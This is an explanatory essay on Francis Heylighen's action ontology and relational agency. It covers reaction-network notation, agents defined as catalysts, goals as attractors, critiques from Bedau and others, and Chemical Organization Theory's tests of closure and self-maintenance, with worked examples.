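# Francis Heylighen's action ontology as a model of agency in AI

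## What the action ontology is and where it comes from

The action ontology is Francis Heylighen's theory of the basic constituents of reality, which is what philosophers call an ontology. Heylighen is a Belgian cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) who trained as a mathematical physicist; cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. His ontology starts with actions, which are elementary processes that turn one set of conditions into another, and treats objects as patterns that such processes keep stable for a while. The more familiar ontology starts with objects, such as particles, stones and bodies, and treats events as things that happen to them. In *Francis Heylighen*, the biography on the university's site, Heylighen says that the building blocks of reality are interactions, and that systems are "merely self-maintaining networks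 of processes".

Heylighen's action ontology offers an answer to the old question of how a physical world can contain anything that acts for the sake of an end. A bacterium swims towards sugar and a commuter runs for a bus, yet both consist of matter, which is usually thought to move only when something pushes it. Heylighen treats action as fundamental, so agency needs no separate origin at higher levels. He defines an agent as whatever a process needs but leaves unchanged, and a goal as a state to which a system returns after a disturbance. Neither definition depends on what the agent is made of, so both can be tried on software. Heylighen's own examples come mostly from physics, life, mind and society, and applying the ontology to AI systems is largely an extension of his work.

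### The picture it rejects

Heylighen and Beigi make the fullest argument against the object-based view, which they call the Newtonian worldview, in their book chapter *Mind outside Brain* (2018). In this worldview, the world is a collection of material bodies that move along fixed trajectories, and one body affects another only by changing its motion, as one gear turns the next. Laplace illustrated the consequence with a thought experiment in which a demon that knew the position and velocity of every piece of matter could calculate everything that will happen. Nobody in such a world chooses between courses of action, because only one is ever open.

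Descartes was sure that the mind makes choices, so he concluded that it cannot be matter. But an immaterial mind has no obvious way to sense a material world, and it could not move a body whose path the laws of mechanics already determine. Few scholars now believe in an immaterial soul. Heylighen and Beigi think most still hold a weaker form of the division between mind and matter, in which the mind is in the brain but somehow separate from the rest of nature, and they blame this on the mechanistic picture of matter.

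Goals raise a further difficulty about time, which Heylighen and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn describe in *Goal-directedness*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of cybernetic philosophy. A mechanical process has its cause in the past, while a goal lies in the future. To a Newtonian, it seems mystical that a state that does not yet exist could influence the present. Teleology, the doctrine that natural processes are determined by their future purpose, allows for that influence. It usually came with vitalism, the belief in a life force outside matter.

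Heylighen and Beigi reply that science itself has abandoned the clockwork view of the world. Quantum field theory treats particles as temporary condensations of fields. Two identical radioactive atoms in identical states will generally decay at different times, and nothing about them reveals which will decay first. At larger scales, a cell constantly makes and breaks down its own molecules, and chaotic systems such as the weather can amplify tiny fluctuations into large effects. *Why Emergence and Self-Organization are Conceptually Simple, Common and Natural* (Heylighen, 2025) also criticizes the old worldview, listing agency, freedom and purpose among the things that worldview cannot accommodate.

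It is not clear that the appeal to indeterminism helps much to explain agency. The 2018 chapter tends to treat the complaint about freedom and the complaint about purpose as one, but they need different remedies. An atom does not pursue a goal merely because nothing determines when it decays, and a fully deterministic device can reach the same end from many starting points. A deterministic computer program would therefore fail a test of freedom from physical causation but could still pass a test of goal-directedness.

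### How an end state can shape behaviour

The solution to the problem of purpose comes from cybernetics, which is older than the action ontology. Heylighen and Joslyn use the example of a thermostat. Suppose it is set to 21° and an open window cools the room to 19°. The thermostat compares the present temperature with the setting, and the difference switches on the heating. As the room warms, the difference shrinks, and at 21° the heating goes off. Each cause in this loop comes before its effect, since somebody chose the setting earlier and the thermostat measures the present temperature. The corrections bring the room back to 21° whether the disturbance was an open window, a draught or a cold night, without the room's future state causing anything.

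This is enough to justify talking about goals, since an observer who knows the setting can predict where the temperature will end up without knowing which windows will open. But the thermostat is an easy case, because its goal is physically present in the dial. A bacterium or a network of chemical reactions has no dial, so Heylighen needs to define a goal more generally, as a state or range of states that a system's own dynamics keep returning it to. Heylighen and Joslyn already allow for this in their entry, where they say that a goal may be a set of acceptable states, like a body temperature between about 35 and 40 degrees.

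### Process philosophy and Turchin

In their chapter, Heylighen and Beigi credit the primacy of action to process metaphysics, the tradition in which philosophers such as Alfred North Whitehead and Henri Bergson took reality to consist of processes. They adopt its thesis but find its prose "rather mystical and obscure". They say that analytic philosophers understandably prefer clear distinctions, but that this preference keeps them within the Newtonian picture and therefore its mind-body problem. Their stated aim is to express a process view of the world in a notation exact enough to calculate with.

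A more direct source is Valentin Turchin, a physicist and computer scientist who founded the Principia Cybernetica Project with Joslyn in 1989 to build an evolutionary philosophy collaboratively. Heylighen joined a year later. Turchin's entry *Action*, in the Principia Cybernetica Web, begins from Schopenhauer's formula that the world is will and representation, and replaces will with action, the part of will that others can perceive. Turchin gives action priority because representations vary from one observer to another, whereas an action either took place or did not. In *The Cybernetic Ontology of Action*, Turchin (1993) then tries to interpret objects, objective description, space and time on that basis. Heylighen and Beigi cite this paper as a source of the term "action ontology".

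An even earlier entry by Joslyn, Heylighen and Turchin (1992), also called *Action*, already has some of the later format. It makes actions the primary categories of the project's ontology and gives each one a direction, with a left side (precondition, cause, input) and a right side (consequence, effect, output). The entry refers to Whitehead.

Turchin goes further than Heylighen's notation requires. He holds that every action is the free choice of some agent, even where physics does not identify the agent. For radioactive decay, he suggests an agent that comes into being to cause the decay and chooses at each moment between decaying and not decaying. He thinks this explains the exponential law of radioactivity, but it does so only if the agent chooses decay with the same probability at every moment. That assumption gives the law without any agent: if the chance of decay per unit of time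 is a constant λ, the fraction of atoms still intact after time t is e^(−λt). Heylighen and Beigi's notation writes the decay of a neutron as a reaction with no agent, neutron → proton + electron + antineutrino. They still describe an atom as "deciding" when to decay, but the formalism does not depend on that description.

### The reaction notation

The basic unit is a reaction, which Heylighen and Beigi write as

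X → Y

where X is an initial condition and Y the condition that follows. Conditions can have parts, and a plus sign joins them:

a + b → e + f

In a reaction such as a + b → e + f, the plus sign means "and". Both a and b must be present, and the reaction produces both e and f. Alternatives go on separate lines. "Match + dry wood → fire" and "lightning + dry wood → fire" together mean that fire needs dry wood and at least one of the two igniters. An ordinary diagram with an arrow to "fire" from each of the three would not show which, if any, is enough on its own.

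Heylighen and Beigi treat three readings of the arrow as roughly equivalent: a transition from one state to the next, a cause producing an effect, or a rule of the form "if X, then Y". The arrow does not imply certainty. A model may contain both X → Y and X → Z, in which case X can lead to Y, Z or both, and each outcome may have its own probability.

Their examples run from particle physics to manners. Four of them show the range:

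| Domain | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Burning of methane | CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O |
| A dog's meal | dog + meat → dog + meat eaten |
| Control of a room's heating by a thermostat | temperature < 21° → switch on heating |
| Everyday manners | see friend → greet friend |

One format can hold all of these because a condition specifies only that some distinguishable kind of thing or situation is present. As a result, the arrow means different things in different rows. The methane reaction obeys a conservation law, with one carbon, four hydrogen and four oxygen atoms on each side. In the greeting, nothing has to balance, and the friend is not consumed as the methane is. In the thermostat row, the left side is a measurement and the right side is a command. The rows share a notation, but we still need chemistry, engineering or psychology to establish what makes a given reaction true.

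The action ontology also leaves a good deal to the modeller's judgement. The dog appears unchanged on both sides of its reaction, which is how Heylighen identifies an agent. A physiologist might prefer "hungry dog + meat → sated dog", in which the dog does change. Neither description is wrong, so which things count as agents depends partly on how finely the modeller divides up the conditions, and this is true of any application of the scheme.

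### Defining states by what can happen in them

Heylighen and Beigi treat actions as fundamental, even though every reaction leads from one condition, X, to another, Y. They anticipate the objection that X and Y must exist before a reaction can lead from one to the other, and answer that one can define a state by the reactions that are possible in it.

What counts as one state depends on which actions are available. For the thermostat, a room at 15° and a room at 18° are in the same state, since both trigger the same action. A room at 23° is in a different state, because the action is not available there. A person in the room may well distinguish 15° from 18°, because they can also put on a sweater.

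Heylighen and Beigi compare this with quantum mechanics, which defines a property through the observation that would establish it. Heylighen's 2025 paper applies the same idea to everyday properties, treating them as relations between an input and an output. To find the colour of a billiard ball, for example, one shines white light on it and looks at the light it reflects; in the dark there is no colour to observe.

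Turchin (1991) had given the idea a mathematical form. Let A be the set of all possible actions. The set of possible states of the world, W, is then the power set of A, that is, the set of all its subsets:

W = P(A)

Each state w is the subset of A containing the actions that are possible in that state. With three actions there are 2³ = 8 conceivable states, from the one in which no action is possible to the one in which all three are, and with ten actions there are 1,024. Turchin admitted that he did not yet know which actions belong in A, and he expected different models to start from different sets.

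It is doubtful that this shows actions come first. If conditions identify a reaction and reactions identify a condition, the definitions are circular. That need not be a flaw, since a whole network can fix the place of each of its elements at once, but it gives neither conditions nor reactions priority. One could as easily start with states and define an action as a pair of them. The mathematics that Heylighen later adopted does something close to that. It starts with a set of resources, the kinds of thing that reactions consume or produce, and defines each reaction as a pair of subsets, its inputs and its outputs. This reverses the order of Turchin's formula, which starts with actions. A reader can therefore use the reaction models without accepting that reality consists entirely of actions.

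The practical case for the approach is stronger than the metaphysical one. A conventional model fixes its components and variables at the start, then uses an equation to describe how the system moves through its possible states. This suits a planet's orbit but is awkward for an ecosystem or an economy, where new kinds of component appear and old ones disappear. A reaction network also needs a list of possible resources, but it can represent a resource appearing or disappearing, and the modeller can add a reaction without rebuilding the rest of the model.

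### From action ontology to relational agency

The phrase "action ontology" is in the subtitle of Heylighen's 2011 paper on the self-organisation of complex, intelligent systems. His chapter with Beigi followed in 2018, in an Oxford University Press volume on socially extended knowledge. The chapter gives its address as the Global Brain Institute, which Heylighen founded at the VUB in 2012 with a private sponsor's money. The institute is named after the idea that people and the internet are coming to form a single distributed intelligence. According to an earlier *Francis Heylighen* page (Heylighen, 2019), he was still its director and was about to take over the VUB's Center Leo Apostel for Transdisciplinary Studies (CLEA) as well. His current biography lists him as CLEA's research director.

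CLEA also hosted a project on the origins of goal-directedness, which ran from 1 December 2020 to 31 August 2023 under Heylighen and Tomas Veloz. According to CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, evolutionary theory can explain why organisms acquire goals that help them survive, such as finding food, but it takes the goal of survival for granted. The researchers looked for the origin of that goal in abstract reaction networks, without assuming any particular molecules. Their main tool was Chemical Organization Theory (COT), a mathematical method for finding the parts of a network that maintain themselves. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) used it in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* to sketch how goal-directed systems might arise. The project's reported results concern simulated reaction networks. CLEA's account mentions AI once, suggesting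 that in later research a model of how goals emerge could help developers build systems that determine their own goals.

The name "relational agency" comes from the same period. Heylighen's *Relational agency* was circulating by January 2022, and MIT Press published it in 2023 as a chapter in a book on purposiveness in evolution. The chapter contrasts relational agency with "the traditional object-based ontology" and traces both ways of thinking back to animism and Greek philosophy. Its immediate target is a biology built on independent, static units such as genes. A review by Heylighen, Beigi and Veloz (2024), *Chemical Organization Theory as a General Modeling Framework for Self-Sustaining Systems*, presents the formal side of the programme, whose only elements are resources and reactions.

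Heylighen's most recent short statement of the ontology is his February 2026 essay, *Relational Agency and the New Paradigm for Prosocial Organization*. It still defines agents by how they respond to conditions with actions, but its emphasis differs from that of the 2018 chapter, which introduces an agent as a given item with a list of reactions attached. In the essay, Heylighen calls agency "a relational achievement" and says that agents are products of interaction, because feedback from other agents and from the environment keeps reshaping how they respond.

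## Finding the agents and goals in a set of reactions

A modeller can identify the agents and goals in a set of reactions in six steps: list the reactions, identify what each one needs but leaves unchanged, group the rules that belong to the same agent, draw those rules as arrows between states, find the states where the arrows end, and disturb the system to see whether it still reaches them. The 2018 chapter by Heylighen and Beigi includes all of these steps but doesn't present them as a numbered procedure.

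### From reactions to an agent's rules

Heylighen and Beigi define an agent as a necessary condition for a reaction that the reaction itself does not affect. In their notation the agent A appears on both sides of the arrow:

A + X → A + Y

A chemist would call A a catalyst, because it enables the conversion of X into Y and is still there afterwards. The chapter then rewrites the reaction as an action that A performs on X:

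A : X → Y

An agent must be necessary for a reaction and still be there afterwards. The moon is still there after a dog has eaten its meat, but the dog would have eaten without the moon, so the moon is not an agent of the meal. The meat is necessary, but the meal uses it up, so it is not an agent either.

"Agent" is a role in a reaction, and the same thing can play a different role in another reaction. Heylighen and Beigi's simplified model of the Earth's ecosystem includes "waste + bacteria → bacteria + minerals + CO₂", in which bacteria are the agent, and "bacteria → waste", in which they die.

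Some odd things also count as agents under this definition. One of the chapter's sample reactions is "glass falls + hard floor → glass breaks". The floor is necessary and is still there afterwards, so a complete version would list it on the right as well, which would make the floor the agent that breaks the glass. Few people would say that a floor acts. It seems to lack a range of responses, and a modeller has to look at more than one reaction to check for that.

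### The seven-rule example

The chapter's main example is an agent with seven rules:

A : X → Y, Y → Z, U → Z, V → W, W → G, E → F, F → G

The letters other than A stand for nine states, and each rule gives what A does in one of them. Joined together, the rules form four paths:

- X → Y → Z
- U → Z
- V → W → G
- E → F → G

No rule starts from Z or G, so the system stays in either state once it arrives, and these two states are the attractors. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* defines an attractor as a region that the system can enter but not leave, and that contains no smaller region of that kind. Without the second condition, the pair {F, G} would also count, since the system cannot leave it. An attractor can have more than one state. If A had an eighth rule, Z → U, the system would alternate between Z and U forever, and the pair would be an attractor.

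The basin of Z consists of X, Y and U, and the basin of G consists of V, W, E and F. All starting points within a basin lead to the same final state, a property that systems theorists call equifinality.

Suppose the system is in G and something pushes it to F. The rule F → G brings it back in one step. Or suppose it is in E and about to move to F, but an outside influence diverts it to W. The rule W → G then takes it to G in the same number of steps as the route through F. In both cases it looks as if A had intervened to make sure of reaching G, which is why Heylighen and Beigi call G a goal.

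A push from G to Y, however, would put the system in the other basin. The rules would then take it to Z, and no rule would bring it back. A therefore defends G only within limits. The rules also don't rank G above Z, so which of the two A "wants" depends on the system's current state.

The example is also simpler than many real cases because each state has at most one rule. If A also had the rule E → Y, the system could go from E to either attractor. For Heylighen and Beigi, a basin contains only the states from which all courses of action lead to the attractor. E would therefore no longer be in G's basin, and a modeller could give only a probability of reaching G from E.

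The diagram raises a problem for the idea that actions define states. In Turchin's formula, a state is the set of actions that are possible in it. If A's seven rules are the only actions, none is possible in Z or G, so the formula makes them the same state. They are distinct only if some other agent reacts differently to each.

### Sensations, desires, intentions and challenges

Heylighen and Beigi give the parts of the diagram psychological names:

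| Term | Part of the diagram | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensation | A condition to which the agent responds | X, Y, U, V, W, E and F |
| Desire, or goal | An attractor | Z and G |
| Intention | A step on the undisturbed path to an attractor | E → F, as a step towards G |
| Challenge | An outside disturbance that makes the system deviate | The push from G to F |

They call the undisturbed path the agent's course of action. The agent does not control its challenges, but it may be able to deal with them by changing course. Heylighen also uses "challenge" more broadly, for any situation in which an agent is better off acting than not acting. In this sense, both a predator and food within reach are challenges.

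This vocabulary comes from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Taking this stance means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever is most likely to satisfy its desires if its beliefs are true. Heylighen and Beigi count sensations as rudimentary beliefs. Their human example is John, who wants to see a football match and believes that the bus is the best way to the stadium. We can predict that John will get on the bus, even if we know that the road is closed and the bus will never arrive.

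Unlike John, A cannot be mistaken, because A sensing X just means that the system is in X. Yet Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, hold that an explanation in terms of goals must leave room for error. They too describe goals as attractors, but as transient ones. Their agent starts an action for the sake of a goal, adjusts it along the way, and then either recognises success and moves on, keeps trying, or gives up. A has no such way of finishing with G, and just has no more rules to apply once it gets there.

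Heylighen and Beigi are inconsistent about how little something needs to be an agent. When they introduce sensations, they call inert pieces of matter "insensitive" because these do not react to specific conditions with specific actions. A few pages later, they say that a stone "feels" the force of gravity. The earlier remark implies that an agent's responses must vary with its situation, which would exclude the floor under the glass, while the later one implies that almost anything can be an agent. They choose the inclusive reading because they see no formal criterion for where the intentional stance stops being appropriate. This brings them close to panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. But they also say that they care less about whether stones really have mental properties than about whether treating them that way helps with prediction. A modeller can therefore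 use the catalyst definition and remain neutral about whether stones have experiences.

### The falling stone

To justify the step from dynamics to desires, Heylighen and Beigi argue that causal and goal-based descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Take a stone of mass m at height h, with g for the acceleration due to gravity. The causal description is that gravity pulls the stone down with a force mg. In the goal-based description, the stone tries to minimise its potential energy, U = mgh. The two agree because a force is the negative slope of the potential energy:

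F = −dU/dh = −mg

Other physical laws have a similar double form. The principle of least action determines a body's whole path by an optimisation condition, and under the second law of thermodynamics, systems maximise entropy. Heylighen and Beigi also cite a proof by Mesarović and Takahara (1975) that the equivalence holds for dynamical systems in general. Since a rational agent is one that optimises something, they conclude that one can in principle translate either description into the other.

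The seven rules show how easy such a translation can be. Give each state a score equal to its distance from an attractor: 0 for Z and G, 1 for Y, U, W and F, and 2 for X, V and E. Every action lowers the score by one, so A now counts as an agent that minimises its score. But the scores are derived from the arrows and add no information to them. The equivalence makes it legitimate to describe a system as pursuing a goal, but does not show that the description adds anything. It also allows us to describe a stone's fall as a desire or a commuter's desire as mechanics, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one kind of description over the other.

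A system can also optimise something without having a goal in the chapter's sense. A frictionless pendulum obeys the principle of least action, but it swings forever without settling, so it has no attractor and therefore no goal.

The argument from prediction is better. Heylighen and Beigi describe a ball rolling down a hill full of stones, gullies and trees. Nobody could calculate its exact path, but anyone who assumes that it wants to be at the bottom can roughly predict where it will end up. They disagree with Dennett, who assumes that the physical stance predicts physical systems more accurately.

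The ball example does not clearly support Heylighen and Beigi. A physicist can also predict, without knowing the exact path, that the ball will come to rest at some low point, because friction drains its energy. This prediction is coarse but still causal. The causal and intentional predictions also differ if the ball falls into a gully halfway down. The ball stays there, whereas a hiker who wanted to reach the valley would climb out. Assuming a desire therefore helps predict what the hiker will do, which fits their more cautious remark that the two stances are equally useful for simple deterministic systems and that the intentional one is easier to use for organisms and societies.

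### The ball in the pit

If every attractor is a goal, a ball at the bottom of a pit has achieved one. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and discusses it using a marble in a bowl. Philosophers have traditionally looked for two signs that a system has a goal. Its behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts when something threatens to stop it. The marble shows both signs, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns after a knock. Bedau quotes Ernest Nagel, who defended this kind of account but admitted that, if all such systems counted as goal-directed, the concept "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous".

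Heylighen and Beigi accept the ball as an agent and distinguish agents by degree. They mention four approximate levels: reactive, state-determined, learning and thinking. A reactive agent, such as a stone, turns an input directly into an effect. A more complex agent has an internal state that keeps some memory of earlier inputs, so it can respond differently to the same condition at different times, or ignore it. This is a fair but incomplete answer to Nagel. Temperature is a useful concept even though everything has one, because temperatures differ. But temperature can be measured, and the chapter offers no comparable measure of agency.

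Bedau doubts that complexity is the right thing to measure. He describes a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, then puts a magnet under a steel bob so that two independent forces restore it. In the most elaborate version, the temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. Each pendulum is more complicated than the last, but none seems any more goal-directed. These examples are a good argument against measuring complexity in general, but a weaker one against measuring memory, because none of the pendulums uses a record of past disturbances to select its response.

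Bedau thinks that goal-directed behaviour also requires value, in that it has to benefit something with interests of its own. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would be part of a goal-directed system, although it would roll exactly as it does in any other bowl. On this view, no list of reactions among marbles and bowls could show whether a system is goal-directed. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach also separates goals from attractors, but he does so because he ties goals to systems that can represent, choose, commit to and pursue them.

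Another way to limit the concept is to use the intentional stance only where it predicts better than the alternatives. This makes agency depend partly on who is predicting and what they know. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) finds a similar dependence on the observer in physics. A goal-directed system brings many initial states to the same end, but the laws of physics are reversible, so different initial states can never become the same state. The ball appears to lose all trace of where it started because its energy has gone into the pit and the air as heat. If the observer counts every molecule of the pit and the air as part of the system, the different histories remain distinct. Whether a system pursues a goal therefore depends on what the observer includes in it. This need not make goals arbitrary, because anyone who writes down a list of reactions has already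 chosen what to include, and where those reactions lead is then a matter of fact.

### Goals that need energy

In later work Heylighen no longer counts the ball. Busseniers and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a goal is not a natural equilibrium, such as a ball at rest at the bottom of a pit, but a far-from-equilibrium state, which takes a continuing supply of energy to reach and maintain. Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, makes this the definition: a goal is a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. He argues that it explains five features by which others had tried to define goal-directedness. A sailing boat, which Busseniers and colleagues contrast with a leaf that goes wherever the wind blows, can illustrate them:

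- **Equifinality:** the boat reaches the same harbour from different starting points.
- **Plasticity:** it can take different routes, and can even zigzag against the wind.
- **Persistence:** it resumes its course after a gust.
- **Concerted action:** the sails, the rudder and the crew work together.
- **Negative feedback:** when the boat drifts to one side, the crew steers it back towards the other.

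According to Heylighen, these features follow from how an attractor compensates for disturbances within its basin. But the marble has most of them too. It reaches the bottom from many sides and by many routes, it returns after a knock, and the force on it opposes its displacement. The requirement that the attractor be far from equilibrium excludes the marble.

A simple way to apply the requirement is to cut off the energy. The marble stays where it is, a heated room in winter drops below 21°, and a bacterium dies. The new definition is narrower than the one from 2018. Under it, the falling stone and the ball on the hill, which Heylighen and Beigi used to illustrate desire, no longer have goals.

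The status of Z and G becomes uncertain, because the seven rules do not mention energy. Both are states in which nothing further happens, which is what an equilibrium looks like. To make G the later kind of goal, a modeller could let it decay and charge A for restoring it:

G → F

A + F + energy → A + G + waste heat

As long as the energy lasts, the system moves back and forth between F and G, much as a room's temperature hovers around the thermostat's setting. The attractor is now this pair of states, and A has to keep working to hold the system there. When the energy runs out, the system stops at F.

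This version still counts more systems as goal-directed than most people would. Bedau mentions the vortex in a draining bathtub, which needs a constant flow of water but has no interests that the water could serve. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, although the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. They cite Heylighen's attractors as one way to understand goal-directedness, but reserve agency for systems that also regulate their interactions with the environment in anticipation of possible futures.

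Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022), in *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks in the origin and evolution*, had already conceded that flames and convection cells maintain themselves, but distinguished living systems by the much wider range of disturbances they can resist. The difference is again one of degree, but resilience is easier to test than complexity because an experimenter can vary the disturbances and record which ones the system survives. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) also treats goals as a matter of degree, and adds that a system must gather reliable information about its environment and use it to keep itself viable. Campbell, in *A Process-Based Model for an Interactive Ontology*, separates far-from-equilibrium systems from "energy wells" such as the marble's resting place, then subdivides the far-from-equilibrium systems by self-maintenance and the ability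 to detect error.

In another respect, the demand may be too strict. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) studied Lenia, a computer simulation in which one rule updates every number in a grid and some patterns hold their shape as they move. They made regions of the grid invisible to four of these patterns and started each one in 360 directions in ten environments. Three of the four tended to turn away from the invisible regions, although nobody had designed a mechanism for this, and the fourth usually died on contact. The researchers describe each pattern as an attractor because it regains its shape after a disturbance it survives, often with a new heading.

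Cool and colleagues conclude that the patterns change direction to serve what looks like a more fundamental goal, keeping their shape. But nothing inside Lenia uses energy, and the computer updates an empty grid the same way it updates one with a pattern. Taken literally, the far-from-equilibrium requirement would mean that these patterns have no goals. Someone who wants to keep the requirement would have to specify what takes the place of energy in a simulation, such as a resource that a pattern uses up in repairing itself.

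## Testing whether a network of reactions maintains itself

Writing an action as A + X → A + Y assumes that the agent, A, is still there after it has acted. That is reasonable for a hard floor, but a bacterium lasts only because it keeps replacing its own molecules. Representing the bacterium by the single letter A leaves out this process, which is what most needs explaining.

Heylighen and Beigi point out that an animal looks no different from an elementary particle in this overall reaction. The difference lies in the reactions inside the animal, which store its memory and determine whether a signal leads to any action.

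In Heylighen and Beigi's account, such an inner network is held together by autopoiesis, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for a system continually producing its own components. To test for this, they use Chemical Organization Theory (COT), which splits autopoiesis into two conditions, closure and self-maintenance.

### Closure and self-maintenance

A set of resources is closed if the reactions among its members produce only members. With the reaction a + b → c, the set {a, b} is not closed, because c is missing. The modeller can close the set by adding c, then anything that c makes possible, and so on until the reactions produce nothing new.

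Closure rules out additions, and self-maintenance rules out losses. A weak version requires only that some reaction produce each resource that the set consumes. Busseniers and colleagues show why this is not enough with a pair of reactions:

2a → b

b → a

Each resource has a reaction that produces it. But two units of a make one unit of b, which makes only one unit of a, so each cycle loses half of what went in.

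To catch such losses we have to count. Let S be a matrix with a row for each resource and a column for each reaction, where each entry is the number of units the reaction produces minus the number it consumes. For this pair:

| | 2a → b | b → a |
|---|---|---|
| a | −2 | +1 |
| b | +1 | −1 |

Let v be a list of how often each reaction runs in some period. Then Sv is the net change in each resource. A set is self-maintaining if there is some v, with a positive entry for every reaction that can run in the set, such that

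Sv ≥ 0

The condition means that all the reactions can run together without reducing the amount of any resource in the set. Here the row for a requires −2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 0, so v₂ must be at least twice v₁. The row for b requires v₁ − v₂ ≥ 0, so v₂ can be at most v₁, and no positive values of v₁ and v₂ satisfy both requirements.

Every entry must be positive because otherwise a modeller could keep any population from dying out by setting its death rate to zero.

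A set that is both closed and self-maintaining is an organization. *Chemical Organization Theory* (Peter and Ibrahim, 2026), a review of the field, describes checking one candidate set as a routine problem in linear programming. Finding all the organizations in a network is harder, because the number of candidate sets doubles with every added resource, but it can still be done for networks of some size. *Chemical organization theory* (Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio, 2018) reports an analysis of a model of sugar metabolism in the bacterium *E. coli*, with 92 kinds of molecule and 197 reactions. The smallest organization had 76 kinds of molecule and contained the metabolism of glucose, while larger ones added lactose or glycerol. The analysis found these divisions, which a biologist would recognise, without using any reaction rates.

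### A model ecosystem

Heylighen and Beigi's own example is their model of the Earth's ecosystem, which has six reactions in all:

1. plants + CO₂ + minerals → plants + O₂
2. plants + animals + O₂ → animals + CO₂ + waste
3. plants → waste
4. animals → waste
5. bacteria → waste
6. waste + bacteria → bacteria + minerals + CO₂

They conclude that the network is closed and self-maintaining, and that none of its components will ever disappear. They are right about closure, since the six reactions produce nothing outside the seven resources. But the network as printed is not self-maintaining. Reaction 1 leaves the number of plants unchanged, while reactions 2 and 3 each remove one, so the net change in plants is −v₂ − v₃, which is always negative. Animals change by −v₄ and bacteria by −v₅, so all three can only decline.

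The slip is probably in the notation. The chapter's comments beside the reactions describe plants and bacteria as growing, and an earlier example in the same chapter has "more plants" on the right-hand side. One repair, which Heylighen and Beigi do not make themselves, is to let each growth reaction yield two units: two plants in reaction 1, two animals in reaction 2 and two bacteria in reaction 6. Then v = (2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2) satisfies the condition:

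| Resource | Net change | With v = (2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | v₁ − v₂ − v₃ | 0 |
| Animals | v₂ − v₄ | 0 |
| Bacteria | v₆ − v₅ | +1 |
| CO₂ | v₂ + v₆ − v₁ | +1 |
| Minerals | v₆ − v₁ | 0 |
| O₂ | v₁ − v₂ | +1 |
| Waste | v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅ − v₆ | +2 |

The repaired network is an organization, but oddly, its plants can persist only if oxygen accumulates forever. For plants not to decline, v₁ must be at least v₂ + v₃, and in that case oxygen grows by at least v₃.

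### What happens after a disturbance

A suitable v may exist even if the reactions never run at those rates. To find out what a network does over time, Busseniers and colleagues assume that each reaction's rate is proportional to the amounts of its inputs, with a constant k. Their examples are algebraic, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

**Inflow and decay.** Resource a enters at a constant rate k₁ and decays at the rate k₂a, so

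da/dt = k₁ − k₂a

and a settles at k₁/k₂. With k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 0.5, that is 20. If someone raises a to 30, decay removes 15 units per unit of time while only 10 come in, so a falls. If someone lowers it to 10, decay removes only 5, so a rises. Either way it returns to 20. But if k₂ doubles, a settles at 10 instead and stays there until the rate changes back.

**A cycle that restores a ratio but not the amounts.** Now suppose a → b runs with rate constant k₁ and b → a with k₂. These reactions never change the total a + b, and the two amounts settle where k₁a = k₂b. With k₁ = 1, k₂ = 2 and a total of 30, they settle at a = 20 and b = 10. If we then add 15 units of a, they settle at a = 30 and b = 15, which restores the ratio but not the original amounts.

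Busseniers and colleagues then add a resource x, which a removes and b produces:

a + x → a (constant k₃)

b → b + x (constant k₄)

Both a and b are agents in these reactions. The amount of x settles at k₄b/(k₃a), which equals k₁k₄/(k₂k₃). With k₃ = 0.1 and k₄ = 2, this is 10. Right after the 15 units of a arrive, x drops because more a is removing it. Once a and b return to their earlier ratio, x returns to 10. The cycle therefore restores the level of x, although it does not restore the total amount of a and b.

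**A catalyst with a threshold.** In the last example a reproduces with the help of a catalyst c, and also decays:

a + c → 2a + c (constant k₁)

a → nothing (constant k₂)

The net rate is da/dt = (k₁c − k₂)a, so a grows only when c is above k₂/k₁. With k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.5, that threshold is 5. At c = 6, a doubles about every seven units of time, without limit. At c = 4, it halves about every seven units and dies out. At exactly 5, it stays at its current amount, so even then nothing restores it after a loss. Yet {a, c} is an organization for any amount of c, because v = (1, 1) makes every net change zero.

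In each example the disturbance changes either an amount or a rate. Busseniers and colleagues distinguish these from changes to the network itself, and apply the same three types to goals:

| Type of change | What changes | Example of a disturbance | Corresponding goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The amounts of resources | Half the animals die | A particular end state, such as a = 20 |
| Process | The rates of reactions | The temperature rises | A lasting pattern of behaviour, such as a fixed ratio of a to b |
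| Structural | The list of resources and reactions | A new species invades | A lasting structure |

A structural change can also be an improvement. If we add one agent that produces a and another that removes it to the a–b cycle, a and b each return to a fixed level after a disturbance, which they could not do in the original cycle. Learning also belongs in this row, because Busseniers and colleagues count the creation of a new form of behaviour as a structural action.

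### Feedback, buffering and feedforward

The return to 20 in the first example is negative feedback, because more of a leads to faster removal of a. A longer loop has negative feedback if it contains an odd number of negative influences. If the number is even, the feedback is positive and deviations grow. For example, more rabbits mean more foxes, but more foxes mean fewer rabbits, so the loop has one negative influence and its feedback is negative. In larger networks, the same resource usually belongs to loops of both kinds, and it is hard to tell from the reactions alone which will prevail.

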